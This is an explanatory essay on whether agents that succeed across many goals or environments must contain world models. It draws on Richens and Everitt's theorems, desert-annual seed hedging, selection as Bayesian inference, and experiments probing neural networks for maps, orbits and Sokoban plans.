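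Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat whose output someone has connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the room gets cold, the thermostat calls for more, which makes the room colder still. A thermostat copes with open windows, crowds of guests and cold nights, but none of these changes what its signal does to the room. An agent that kept succeeding after such rewirings would have to keep track of which device does what. (Strictly speaking, the example falls outside the theorem, which excludes tasks where an agent acts on its surroundings to reach a goal.)

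A plant that responds to a forecast comes closer to meeting the condition, because the forecast works like an announcement. If the plant responds as well as possible, someone who knew its germination fractions, the yield and the survival rate of dormant seeds could calculate the chance of a good year after each forecast. But the theorem also requires suitable responses when someone interferes with the causes. If a gardener waters desert soil in November, the seeds that respond to moisture will germinate, although the watering gives no information about the rest of the winter. Richens and Everitt expect an agent robust to a smaller set of changes to still need some causal knowledge, but less than the full network.

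Hedgers are also not counterexamples to the theorems when the changes are unannounced, because no single germination fraction is close to the best in every desert in the table.

### Strategies with no regret and no model

Some strategies do as well as possible without any model, and the theorems need separate conditions to exclude them. One is to take an action that is best in every environment. If carrying an umbrella has no downside, a walker can take one every day without needing a forecast. Richens and Everitt exclude such cases by assuming that the best policy depends on the environment.

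A conservative hedge does tolerably in every environment, but it is not an action of this kind, because another option does much better in some of them. When the risky option in the earlier example succeeds, a lineage that took the safe option gets 1.8 instead of 3.8, which is 53 percent less. If the risky option began to succeed nine times in ten, the lineage would grow faster by switching to it.

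A system can also have no regret because it has only one goal. The sensorless gripper lines up a rectangular part from every starting angle, and the wall-follower reaches the exit of every maze without loops, so no policy could succeed more often at either task. But the wall-follower's rule doesn't determine how to bet, before setting out, on whether the exit is more than ten turns away.

Richens and colleagues compare inferring an agent's environment from its behavior with inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the agent's goal instead. Watching an agent in one environment usually isn't enough to determine its goal, because many goals would lead to the same behavior there. Similarly, an observer usually can't determine the environment from how an agent pursues a single goal. For example, a robot that keeps pressing a button until a door opens is doing the right thing whether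 the button works nine times in ten or once in a thousand.

Goals that an agent must achieve with its next action are no more revealing, as Richens and colleagues proved for myopic agents. Many cue-triggered responses may serve such goals, as when an animal pulls its foot off a hot stone.

### A library of fixed plans

None of these conditions excludes open-loop control as such. A robot could store a plan for every goal in the door test, each beginning with raising one hand and continuing with a very long list of randomly generated moves. The robot looks up the plan for its goal and carries it out without sensing anything. Since the goals have no deadline, it will almost certainly press the button 50 times before the list runs out, and no other way of moving would give it noticeably better odds.

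An observer can read the door's probability from this library by finding the value of *k* at which the chosen plan changes. Each plan runs without feedback, but the choice between plans depends on how the door behaves. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. The library is such a policy, and it satisfies the theorem's conclusion without planning.

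The library of plans would also be large. Richens and colleagues tested their method in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which has 20 × 5 × 20, or 2,000, transition probabilities. With 50 goals for each probability, the library would need 100,000 plans. An agent that instead stored the 2,000 probabilities could work out the first action of every plan. A library for all possible goals is infeasible because, as Cifuentes points out, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth.

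*What environment properties select agents for world modeling* considers when a limited library of stored responses is enough. It assumes that similar situations call for similar actions, so a system in a new situation can adapt the responses it has stored for the most similar ones. This works until new situations are typically too unlike any in the library. The essay argues that training or evolution then favors systems that work out what situation they are in. The sketch is plausible but depends on a measure of similarity between situations that the essay doesn't manage to specify.

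In most environments, a library of blind plans would also fail some of the goals that the theorem's full premise covers. Suppose a lamp is about to turn red or green with equal probability, and the goal is to press the button of the same color as soon as it does. A robot that can see the lamp always succeeds, while one with a fixed plan succeeds half the time, so its regret is 50 percent. With ten equally likely colors, its regret would be 90 percent. The library passes the door test because that test doesn't require reacting to events.

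In a deterministic environment, a robot that knows its starting state gains nothing from sensing. It could have an optimal fixed plan for every goal, just as a fixed list of motor commands can swing up an undisturbed pendulum. But each plan has to lead to its goal, so one can still work out from the full set of plans what every action does in every state.

### How often the conditions hold

The theorems' defenders can say that blind strategies fail as soon as general competence is required. Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can learn to handle a wide range of long tasks without also learning how its environment works.

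Their experiments suggest that this holds even for agents that fail at some goals. They trained an agent on increasing amounts of experience in the 20-state environment and tested it on goals of various depths. At every depth it failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to it. They could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell as the agent learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

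They also suggest how nature might impose such a standard. If an animal had to solve either-or tasks at the first attempt because failure could kill it, it would need low regret and therefore a world model. This may be true of an animal with few offspring, but they overlook the alternative that desert annuals use. Each seed has only one attempt, but the lineage produces thousands of seeds every year and can survive losing most of them. Hedging across individuals can replace getting things right the first time, but only in lineages with offspring to spare. A company with a single expensive robot can't hedge this way.

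Critics can reply that evolution, training and ordinary tests rarely demand so much. A plant lineage has one goal, growth, and gets no explicit signal of changes in climate. The philosopher Patricia Churchland, quoted in *Fusions of Consciousness*, similarly argues that a brain's more elaborate way of representing the world is an advantage only if it suits the organism's way of life. Engineers often train a robot on one task and report its average success, and a fixed gait may be enough to do well on that measure.

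The causal theorem is especially demanding. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, the fellowship essay discussed earlier, points out that the permitted mixtures of changes can give a variable any distribution. An agent that has to handle a broader set of changes is less like a real agent.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to the theorem about goals. It considers deterministic agents that act only on their goal and the present state. If such an agent is less than optimal, then for any regret limit below 1, it exceeds the limit on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. Small errors can compound over many steps. An agent with 99 percent of the best policy's chance of success on each of a hundred independent steps has only about 37 percent of that policy's chance of completing them all.

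This makes uniform success over all goals an unrealistic standard. It doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who fix the maximum depth in advance, and it doesn't cover agents that remember what they have done so far. Lu and colleagues add that success at a real task often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website, and that an agent can succeed with a completely wrong model of everything else.

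They propose testing one transition at a time, using only goals whose best success rate depends on that transition. At a depth of 101, with a regret of 0.1 on those goals and a true probability of 0.5, the agent's policy determines an estimate with an error of at most about 0.037, half what the original theorem allows. However, their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check what an agent has learned only when the tester already knows that probability.

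Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, take a position between the two sides in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026). They prove that an agent that can carry out a set of basic skills on instruction must have a partial world model, which predicts the results of those skills in the situations where they work. For example, a robot that can reliably pick up a block within its reach must have information about what happens when it closes its gripper there, but may have none about what happens when it pushes the table over.

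On this view, the model a system must have is only as broad as the competence it has shown. A lineage that germinates the same fraction of its seeds every year and only has to survive may need no model at all. This refutes the informal argument that success in many different environments requires knowledge of how they work. It doesn't refute the theorems, because a blind strategy either falls short of the success they require or, like the library of plans, contains the information they imply it must have.

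## Where the knowledge behind a blind strategy resides

A lineage that germinates the same fraction of its seeds every year may need no model to survive, but the fraction itself can carry information about the desert. In the earlier seed example, good years come 60 percent of the time and the best fraction to germinate is 56.5 percent. An observer who knows the yield *Y* of a germinated seed in a good year and the chance *s* that a dormant seed survives can reverse Cohen's formula to find the frequency of good years:

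p = (g∗(Y − s) + s) / Y

With a yield of ten and a survival rate of 0.8, this gives (0.565 × 9.2 + 0.8)/10, or 0.6. The observer needs no rainfall record, but has to assume that natural selection has brought the lineage to the best fraction. Selection is weak near that fraction. A lineage that germinates 50 percent of its seeds grows only 0.7 percent a year more slowly than the best one, and the observer would infer from it that 54 percent of years are good.

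The result is a single number about the average of past years. The observer can't tell from it whether next year will be good or whether good years come in runs. The observer also doesn't learn what germinating or staying dormant leads to, because the calculation already required knowing *Y* and *s*. In a species with a yield of three and 90 percent survival, the same germination fraction would imply that 70 percent of years are good. If no seeds germinate, the observer learns only that the frequency of good years is at most *s*/*Y*, which is 8 percent in the earlier example.

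### How much an optimal policy reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an observer learns about an environment from being told the optimal policy for a single task. The environment has *n* states and *m* actions, and the agent's reward depends on the state. The observer knows the task but nothing about the environment, so it treats all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. Learning the optimal policy then provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information.

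A policy in this setting picks one of *m* actions in each of *n* states, so there are mⁿ policies. For any two policies, swapping the effects of their chosen actions in every state where they differ turns each environment in which the first is best into one in which the second is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible environments, and ties have probability zero. Learning which policy is best reduces the range of possible environments by a factor of mⁿ, which provides n log₂ m bits of information.

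For the environment in Richens and colleagues' experiments, with 20 states and 5 actions, that comes to about 46 bits. Writing down its 2,000 transition probabilities to the nearest percent would take several thousand bits.

The result holds even for an agent that looks only one step ahead, as long as it might start in any state. This is consistent with the earlier result about myopic agents, because the 46 bits only concern which actions are better than others.

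The policy "always take the first action" is best in as many environments as any other policy, so it also provides 46 bits. Yet an agent could follow it by storing one instruction. The bits therefore measure what an observer can infer from knowing that a policy is optimal, and an agent may store much less. Harwood and colleagues say that their result makes no claim about the form of an internal model. They also assume that the agent sees the state, has no memory, is exactly optimal and never acts at random. They leave random policies to future work, so the result doesn't yet cover an agent that hedges by randomizing.

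Someone who picked one of the 5²⁰ policies at random would have about one chance in 95 trillion of finding the best. If a blind strategy fits its environment this well, some process that depended on the environment probably shaped it.

### Genes

For organisms, that process is usually natural selection. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* (Shea, 2012) gives the example of the purple-throated carib, a hummingbird. Males grow bills that match the short, straight flowers they feed on, while females grow longer, curved bills that match the flowers of a different species. Neither sex needs contact with the flowers to develop the right shape. The match arose because birds with better-fitting bills left more offspring, so the genetic variants behind those bills became more common.

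*Three epigenetic information channels and their different roles in evolution* (Shea, Pen and Uller, 2011) compares this selection-based information with information that an organism detects. In the paper's model, a population lives in two habitats that favor different forms, and a few individuals migrate between them each generation. Some individuals sense their habitat and develop to match it, with occasional errors. Others inherit their form.

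Suppose that 1 percent of individuals migrate, that sensing is wrong 5 percent of the time, and that the wrong form halves an individual's fitness. About 6 percent of the individuals that sense their habitat have the wrong form, compared with 2 percent of those that inherit their form, because selection keeps removing the mismatched ones. Inheritance therefore replaces sensing, even though no individual in the inheriting lineages ever detected its habitat. If the wrong form reduces fitness by only 10 percent, selection removes mismatches more slowly, about 10 percent of individuals that inherit their form have the wrong one, and sensing does better.

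Similarly, desert annuals inherited a suitable germination fraction without any plant having to count good years, because lineages with less suitable fractions grew more slowly.

### The makeup of a population

While several types are still competing, their relative numbers also hold information. Suppose a population consists of a wet-year type and a dry-year type, each of which doubles in its own kind of year and halves in the other. These are the payoffs in an example from Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*. Two wet years have the following effect:

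| | Wet-year type | Dry-year type | Share of wet-year type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After one wet year | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| After two wet years | 400 | 25 | 94% |

Now consider a forecaster who thinks that either 80 percent or 20 percent of years are wet and initially finds both equally likely. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, tells the forecaster to multiply each hypothesis's probability by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. After one wet year, the first hypothesis has a probability of

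(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

After another wet year it has a probability of 0.94. The forecaster's probabilities match the shares of the wet-year type exactly.

Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry (2019) match the terms of selection to those of Bayesian inference in *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning*. A type's share of the population corresponds to the probability of a hypothesis, its fitness to the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and the population's average fitness to the rescaling factor. They credit the observation to Harper's *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) and Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009).

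Cohen's seeds fit this pattern exactly. Each genotype's germination fraction corresponds to a hypothesis about the frequency of good years, and the formula at the start of this section gives that frequency. Germinating 35 percent of seeds corresponds to the hypothesis that 40 percent of years are good, and germinating 56.5 percent to the hypothesis that 60 percent are. In each good year the second genotype gains on the first by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and in each bad year it loses by the same factor. After six good years and four bad ones, it has gained by a factor of 2.25. A forecaster who began with even odds and saw the same years would favor the 60 percent hypothesis by 2.25 to 1.

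While many genotypes compete, their shares of the population amount to a range of probabilities for different climates. Once one genotype has taken over, only its fraction remains, and the population can't revise it until mutation or migration supplies an alternative. Shalizi similarly compares Bayesian updating to natural selection without new variation, which drives a population toward the fittest types but reduces its diversity.

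Bettencourt and colleagues treat each type as a probabilistic model of the environment and show that selection favors the type whose implied probabilities are closest to the true ones. They also conclude that each type's share of the population comes to match the frequency of its environment. This doesn't follow if the types breed true. If 60 percent of years are wet, the wet-year type grows 16-fold relative to the other in a typical decade, so it eventually makes up almost the whole population. A lasting mixture requires a genotype that produces both types.

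Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, objects that the match with Bayes' theorem is exact only for an infinite population without mutation. Mutation may be less of a problem than this suggests. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* matches it to the step in which a forecaster allows for possible changes in conditions since the last observation. Microbes that switch type at the same rate as their environment changes make roughly the right allowance.

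Iacovacci's other objection is stronger. Many systems in which things grow in proportion to their size follow the same equation, and most of them don't make inferences. For example, if someone leaves money in two accounts with different interest rates, the share in the account with the higher rate rises in the same way.

No member of the population consults the shares either. *Informations in models of evolutionary dynamics* (Rivoire, 2015) notes that each organism responds only to what it inherits and senses.

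### Internal states and inherited markers

An individual can also carry information about recent conditions without having sensed them. Law and Xue modeled seeds whose chance of germinating depends on their age. In their simulations, good spells last five years on average and can end at any time, while bad spells usually last between three and seven years.

A plant that germinates in a bad year leaves no seeds, so any new seed must come from a good year. In this environment, only about half of all years are good, but a good year is followed by another 80 percent of the time. A new seed will therefore probably face a good year next. An older seed may be in the middle of a bad spell, and it does best to stay dormant for about as long as such spells last. Seeds that germinate at the wrong point in the cycle die, so the ages of the survivors become correlated with the weather.

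Law and Xue found that a lineage could grow faster if its seeds could distinguish more ages, until this memory covered a typical bad spell. If each year was independent of the last, age carried no information, and the best strategy was again to germinate a constant fraction of the seeds. The seeds need some internal process that changes with age, but they don't need a sensor for rain.

In other species, the parent senses the environment. Shea, Pen and Uller describe a herb, *Campanulastrum americanum*, whose seedlings live for one year or two, depending on whether their mother grew in the shade of a wood or in a sunny gap. Seeds usually fall near their mother, so the light she grew in is a useful guide to the light they will get.

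*Optimized Bacteria are Environmental Prediction Engines* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2018) analyzes what is best for bacteria to remember. In the model, bacteria carry heritable chemical markers, such as methyl groups attached to DNA. At each step, a bacterium updates its marker based on the old marker and what it observes, and the marker sets the odds of producing each type.

Suppose an antibiotic has a 10 percent chance of appearing in any hour that follows a clear one. It always lasts two hours and is followed by at least one clear hour. Every record of past hours, however long, leads to one of three predictions: the drug has a 10 percent chance of appearing if the last hour was clear, it is certain after one hour of exposure, and a clear hour is certain after two. A bacterium with three markers can therefore predict as well as one that remembers everything. Marzen and Crutchfield call each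 group of pasts that lead to the same prediction a causal state, and show that causal states are the best memories when storage is limited. Under some further assumptions, the markers raise the growth rate by exactly their mutual information with the coming environment.

In this model, the genotype supplies the rules for updating the marker and choosing a type, while the marker records where the bacteria are in the pattern. These bacteria observe their environment, so they aren't blind. Without markers, they would hedge in fixed proportions, from which an observer could recover only how often each environment occurs. The result describes an optimum and doesn't establish that real bacteria reach it.

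### The designer

Machines can be blind because someone else has worked out what they should do. The sensorless gripper described earlier, for example, follows a plan that a planner computed from the part's outline. But an observer couldn't infer a rectangle's proportions from its two-squeeze plan, because without friction the same plan works for any rectangle that is longer than it is wide.

If the climate changes, a desert annual's lineage can improve its germination fraction only through further selection, because the plant has no planner to work out a new strategy.

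### Behaving as if Bayesian

When selection has tuned an organism's responses well enough, the organism may behave as though it were calculating probabilities. Okasha gives an argument for this in *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*. An animal is looking for food in a place where there is no predator half the time, a snake a third of the time and a leopard a sixth of the time. Its expected number of offspring depends on what it does:

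| Action | No predator | Snake | Leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb a tree | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Before acting, the animal receives a signal that reliably indicates whether a predator is present, but not which kind. If it ignores the signal and always stays put, it averages 5 offspring. If it responds to danger by fleeing, which has the best worst case, it averages 5.67. A Bayesian would climb, because two thirds of predators are snakes, and would average 6.33.

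Okasha proves that no policy can do better than choosing, for each signal, the action with the highest expected payoff given that signal. A policy's average payoff is the sum of its payoffs after each signal, weighted by how often the signal occurs, so making the best choice for each signal maximizes that average. Selection should therefore favor animals that behave like Bayesians.

But the animal can achieve this with the rule "climb if there is danger, otherwise stay put". An observer who knew the payoffs could infer from this rule only that snakes make up at least 40 percent of predators. Okasha therefore distinguishes animals that follow a simple rule from those that have belief-like states and revise them.

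The argument also assumes that individuals face separate risks. It fails for shared risks such as the weather, because average offspring is the wrong measure of success there. Okasha cites Robson's result that the best behavior in such cases maximizes expected offspring under distorted probabilities, which give extra weight to conditions in which the whole population does badly.

For the seeds, we can find these probabilities by dividing the chance of each kind of year by the lineage's growth factor in that year, then rescaling so that they sum to one. This gives a good year an 8 percent chance, compared with the true 60 percent. At 8 percent, germinating and dormant seeds would both average 0.8 offspring, so neither choice is better, which is consistent with some seeds doing each. Curry and Grafen showed that we can keep the true probabilities if we instead assume that each individual maximizes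 its share of the population's total reproduction. So the same seeds behave as if they believed that good years come 8 percent of the time or 60 percent of the time, depending on what the observer assumes they maximize.

Wentworth similarly reads the Kelly criterion as a selection theorem. Gamblers who maximize the average logarithm of their wealth almost certainly end up richer than the rest in the long run, so we should expect to find them later on. This doesn't imply that anyone ought to bet that way. We can use the theorem to ascribe to these gamblers a probability for each outcome and a preference for logarithmic wealth, but only on the basis of their bets. In the earlier example of an even-money bet that wins 60 percent of the time, a gambler who stakes 20 percent of their wealth out of habit does as well as one who calculated that figure.

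### Information an observer can recover and information a system uses

Whether the blind seeds have a model of their climate depends on what counts as a model. On one view, they have one if someone could recover information about the environment from their policy. Harwood and colleagues call this information an "implicit world model".

The other view requires the system to use the information. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several fields understand representation, argues that information in one part of a brain may not count as a representation if no other part receives it, because it would then play no role in behavior. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria, which require that a pattern of activity in a language model carry information about some feature and that the model use that information to perform its task.

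These criteria don't clearly exclude the seeds. The inherited fraction affects how many seeds germinate, and its fit with the climate explains why the lineage does well. Shea argues that genes can represent conditions in the environment, because the machinery that reads DNA during development evolved to produce the forms that past selection favored. Such a representation can also be wrong, for example when the climate changes and the inherited form no longer fits.

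The seeds cannot predict the consequences of an action. Their germination fraction already combines the frequency of good years with the yield and the survival rate, and nothing in the seed can separate these factors again. The seeds in Law and Xue's model come closer to prediction, because their age changes with recent conditions and affects what they do. But they too follow a fixed rule, without comparing the outcomes of germinating and waiting.

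A biologist can use recoverable information to estimate how often good years come. The information is also evidence that selection, learning or a designer fitted the strategy to its surroundings, but it is not enough to predict how a system will handle a new goal.

A botanist who wants as many seeds as possible, on average, after one year should make every seed germinate, because a germinating seed yields an average of six seeds, compared with 0.8 for a dormant one. If they would rather be almost certain of having some seeds left, they should keep a large stock dormant. Someone who knows the frequency of good years, the yield and the survival rate can work out both answers, even if they learned the frequency from the plants' own behavior. Only the botanist can use this information for new goals. Left alone, the plants would go on germinating 56.5 percent of their seeds.

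Evidence that a system uses information for one task doesn't settle the matter either. Harding's criteria apply to a particular task, and *Representation in large language models* objects that this makes claims about representation much less general. To predict success at new goals, we would need evidence that the system can use the same information for different purposes. Following an optimal policy for one task isn't such evidence, because a system can do that whether it stores a fixed answer or works the answer out.

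## How to test whether a successful system uses a model

To tell a system that stores a fixed answer from one that works the answer out, a researcher has to change something that affects only one of them, and no single change separates all the strategies.

### Individuals and groups

A lineage that hedges can do well over the decades while most of its members fail, so a record of the lineage's success hides how it succeeds. Suppose each of fifty tries has a 5 percent chance of success. If the tries are independent, at least one succeeds 92 percent of the time. For *k* tries that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

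1 − (1 − p)^k

If all fifty depend on the same rain, they succeed or fail together, and the group succeeds only 5 percent of the time. So a group that does much better than its members must have members that fail on different occasions, either because they face separate risks or because they differ in type.

Researchers often score language models this way, sampling many answers to a problem and counting the problem as solved if any answer is right. They call this measure pass@k or coverage. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) treats pass@k as the main measure of a model's capacity to reason.

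Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare language models before and after training that rewards correct answers. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the original models overtook them with dozens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 tries per problem. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made the models better at finding solutions already within their reach, but reduced the range of problems they could solve.

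Some of the rare successes could be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. On one set of school mathematics problems, the original model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them it had reached at least one correct answer through correct reasoning. Lucky guesses are more likely when there are few possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, on which an original model reached a perfect score after 8,192 tries. Picking one of the 30 answers at random each time would give a 97 percent chance of hitting the right one within a hundred tries.

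Dragoi and colleagues propose counting the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its tries. The original model solved 15 percent of unfamiliar problems from five mathematics tasks in at least a fifth of its tries, but only 1 percent in at least four fifths. The best of the trained models solved 34 percent at the lower threshold and 23 percent at the higher one.

An average over problems can hide this difference. One model might solve each problem on 5 percent of tries, while another always solves 5 percent of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 5 percent with one try, but with fifty tries the first scores 92 percent and the second still scores 5 percent. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting scores for several numbers of tries, from 1 to 256, because training can raise the single-try score while lowering the score with many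 tries.

Success over many samples shows that a model can produce a right answer, but something else has to pick that answer out. An automatic checker does this for the models, and drought does so for the desert annuals by leaving only dormant seeds alive. A user without a checker who takes the first answer gets the success rate for one try.

High individual reliability makes hedging an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that a system uses a world model. For example, the sensorless gripper aligns almost every part, and a language model can give a memorized answer every time.

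### Removing or falsifying cues

Experimenters can remove a cue to test whether a system relies on it, and falsify the cue to learn how the system uses it. In the earlier seed example, a lineage that responds as well as possible to a 90 percent forecast multiplies by 2.74 a year, while a blind hedger multiplies by 1.92. If an experimenter shuffled the forecasts so that they no longer matched the years, the first lineage would multiply by 1.18 a year. If the experimenter reversed every forecast, that lineage would shrink by half each year. Neither change would affect the growth of the blind hedger or of a lineage that followed a fixed program.

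A system with a model may be able to detect a false cue. Suppose someone seals the garden's soil probe in a dry bag. A feedback controller will keep the valve open until the bed floods. A controller that also measures water flow and has a model of the soil can work out that the bed can't still be dry after so much watering. But if the probe is its only source of information, even a controller with a model can't tell that the reading is false. Being fooled is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks a model.

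A system that doesn't react when a cue disappears may use no cues at all, or it may use a different one. The experiments on desert annuals had this problem because they could vary only the cues researchers had thought of.

### Interrupting a course of action

An open-loop program can't respond to an interruption, so pushing a system off course can test whether it is running one. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with neural networks that give directions in Manhattan. The networks learned from sequences of moves from a starting point to a destination, and never saw a map. A network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of places 97 percent of the time, and nearly all its moves were legal.

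Legal moves alone are poor evidence that a system uses a model. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program with no information about the board can pick columns at random and still make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the Manhattan data because complete routes reveal errors that are hard to detect one step at a time.

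For the detour test, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of a network's moves with random legal ones and let it continue. The table gives the share of rides that still reached the destination by legal moves:

| Chance of a detour at each move | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

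The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 moves. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each move, about 68 percent of rides of that length would have no detour, which is close to the 69 percent that succeeded. The network trained on shortest routes therefore seems to have failed after almost any detour, as a fixed list of turns would.

The network trained on random walks did far better, but when the detours were the moves it rated least likely, its success at the highest detour rate fell to 51 percent. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by its routes, which included streets that ran in impossible directions. They concluded that none of their networks had recovered the real street map.

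In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the inside of these networks and found that the one trained on random walks has an accurate map. They could identify 99.6 percent of intersections from its internal activity with at least 90 percent accuracy. They then edited that activity to represent a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93 percent of 200 trials, the network then made the move that would reach the destination from the new intersection. When they inserted the patterns for random intersections instead, this happened in only 8 percent of trials.

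The network fails under detours largely because it loses track of its position. Its patterns for different intersections overlap. When it has made many moves and is still far from the destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The network then makes a move that would be legal at that other intersection. Strengthening the correct signal raised success in Beckmann and colleagues' version of the detour test from 63 to 72 percent, so this problem explains some of the failures but perhaps not all.

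Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 percent of intersections from the activity of the network trained on shortest routes, although the network did represent the direction of the destination. It apparently found shortest routes without an accurate map of most of the city. Both networks fail when there are enough detours, so the test can't distinguish the network that lacks the map from the one that has it.

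A detour changes the taxi's position but not the streets. A harder test changes the effects of the system's actions, for example by closing a bridge or reversing a motor partway through. A fixed program continues as before, and a system that follows cues responds to them as usual. A feedback controller can often recover without a model, as long as its actions still reduce the error. Recovery is better evidence of a model when the right response increases the error at first, as when a driver has to head away from the destination to reach an open bridge. Even a system that plans with a model will fail at first if it has no evidence of the change.

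### Changing the goal

A new goal in the same environment tests whether a system can use what it knows for another purpose. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave such a test to a network that predicts the orbits of planets. It had trained on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new ones had an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation a prediction accounts for, and 1 is perfect.)

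Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. A network that predicted orbits by calculating forces should learn this task from a few examples, but this network's predictions were poor. When they searched for the formula that best described the predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of these formulas didn't include distance. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law, so the task was learnable.

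Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received positions. Each coordinate was a label for one of 7,000 intervals, and the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, which made distances hard to calculate.

Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, with random noise added. A network given 100 past positions represented the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but forces with an R² of only about 0.9. A network given only two positions represented forces better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The network given 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because the extra positions made it less sensitive to noise.

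A network that fails the force test may therefore have a model of another kind. An ellipse is enough to predict where an undisturbed planet will go, but not where it will go after a collision. Liu and colleagues measured only which quantities they could read from the networks, so they didn't establish that the networks calculate with them.

Failure at a new goal doesn't prove that a system lacks a model. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with a good model may still do badly because it makes planning errors. Success is more informative, provided the system's history can't have supplied a stored answer. Even then, a feedback controller can meet some new goals, such as a lower moisture target, without any prediction.

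### Asking for bets at several odds

An observer can get numerical estimates from a system's choices by changing its goal in small steps. In the bets described earlier, a robot predicts whether a door will open more than *k* times in 50 presses, and the observer looks for the value of *k* at which the robot's prediction changes.

Richens and colleagues used this kind of test in the 20-state experiment described earlier. They recovered transition probabilities from an agent that failed some goals completely. The agent learned from records of random actions, and the researchers varied the length of the records to produce more and less capable versions.

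To compare the versions, they found the greatest goal depth at which each one's average regret was at most 0.04. The average error in the recovered probabilities was roughly proportional to one over the square root of this depth, so a version that could handle goals four times as deep had about half the error. They trained ten agents for each length of record to check that the pattern didn't depend on a single training run.

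The test requires little observation because, as Nayebi points out, the observer needs only the agent's first choice for each goal. But a single estimate can mislead. For a robot that always tosses a fair coin, Nayebi's method of adding up the betting probabilities gives (51 × 0.5 − 0.5)/50 = 0.5, however often the door opens. The robot would therefore seem well informed about a door that opens half the time. Testing it with doors that open more or less often would show that it isn't, because the estimate would stay at 0.5.

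Like the library of plans described earlier, a stored table of good bets would pass on every door without any planning.

### Looking for a plan inside

To find out whether a system uses its information, researchers have to examine and alter its internal states. They often begin with a probe, a simple program trained to read some fact from a network's activity. A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. In the network trained on shortest routes, Vafa and colleagues' probe identified the current intersection 91 percent of the time, yet the network still failed when it had to take detours. In a later paper on orbits, they add that when a probe can read several descriptions of the world from a network, it can't show which one the network uses.

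In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) went beyond probing in their study of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, and its designers gave it no model of the game.

Bush and colleagues first trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Probes given the network's activity did much better than probes given only the board, so they weren't just computing the moves from the board. The researchers then tracked how these predictions changed as the network ran. Routes grew outward from boxes and backward from targets, and in some examples the network replaced a short, blocked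 route with a longer one. The predictions became more accurate when the network had to wait five moves before acting.

Finally, they altered the plans. In 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, they inserted the pattern for "never enter" along the short route and the pattern for a first step onto the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the network solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases, compared with about 30 percent when they inserted random patterns. In another 200 levels, similar edits made the network push a box along the long route in 56 to 81 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random patterns.

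Richens and colleagues warn that evidence from editing an agent's representations risks circular reasoning. Such evidence requires the agent to respond suitably to the edits, which they regard as close to assuming a causal world model from the start. The objection is weaker when researchers measure the response, as Bush and colleagues did, because the edits could have failed to produce a suitable one.

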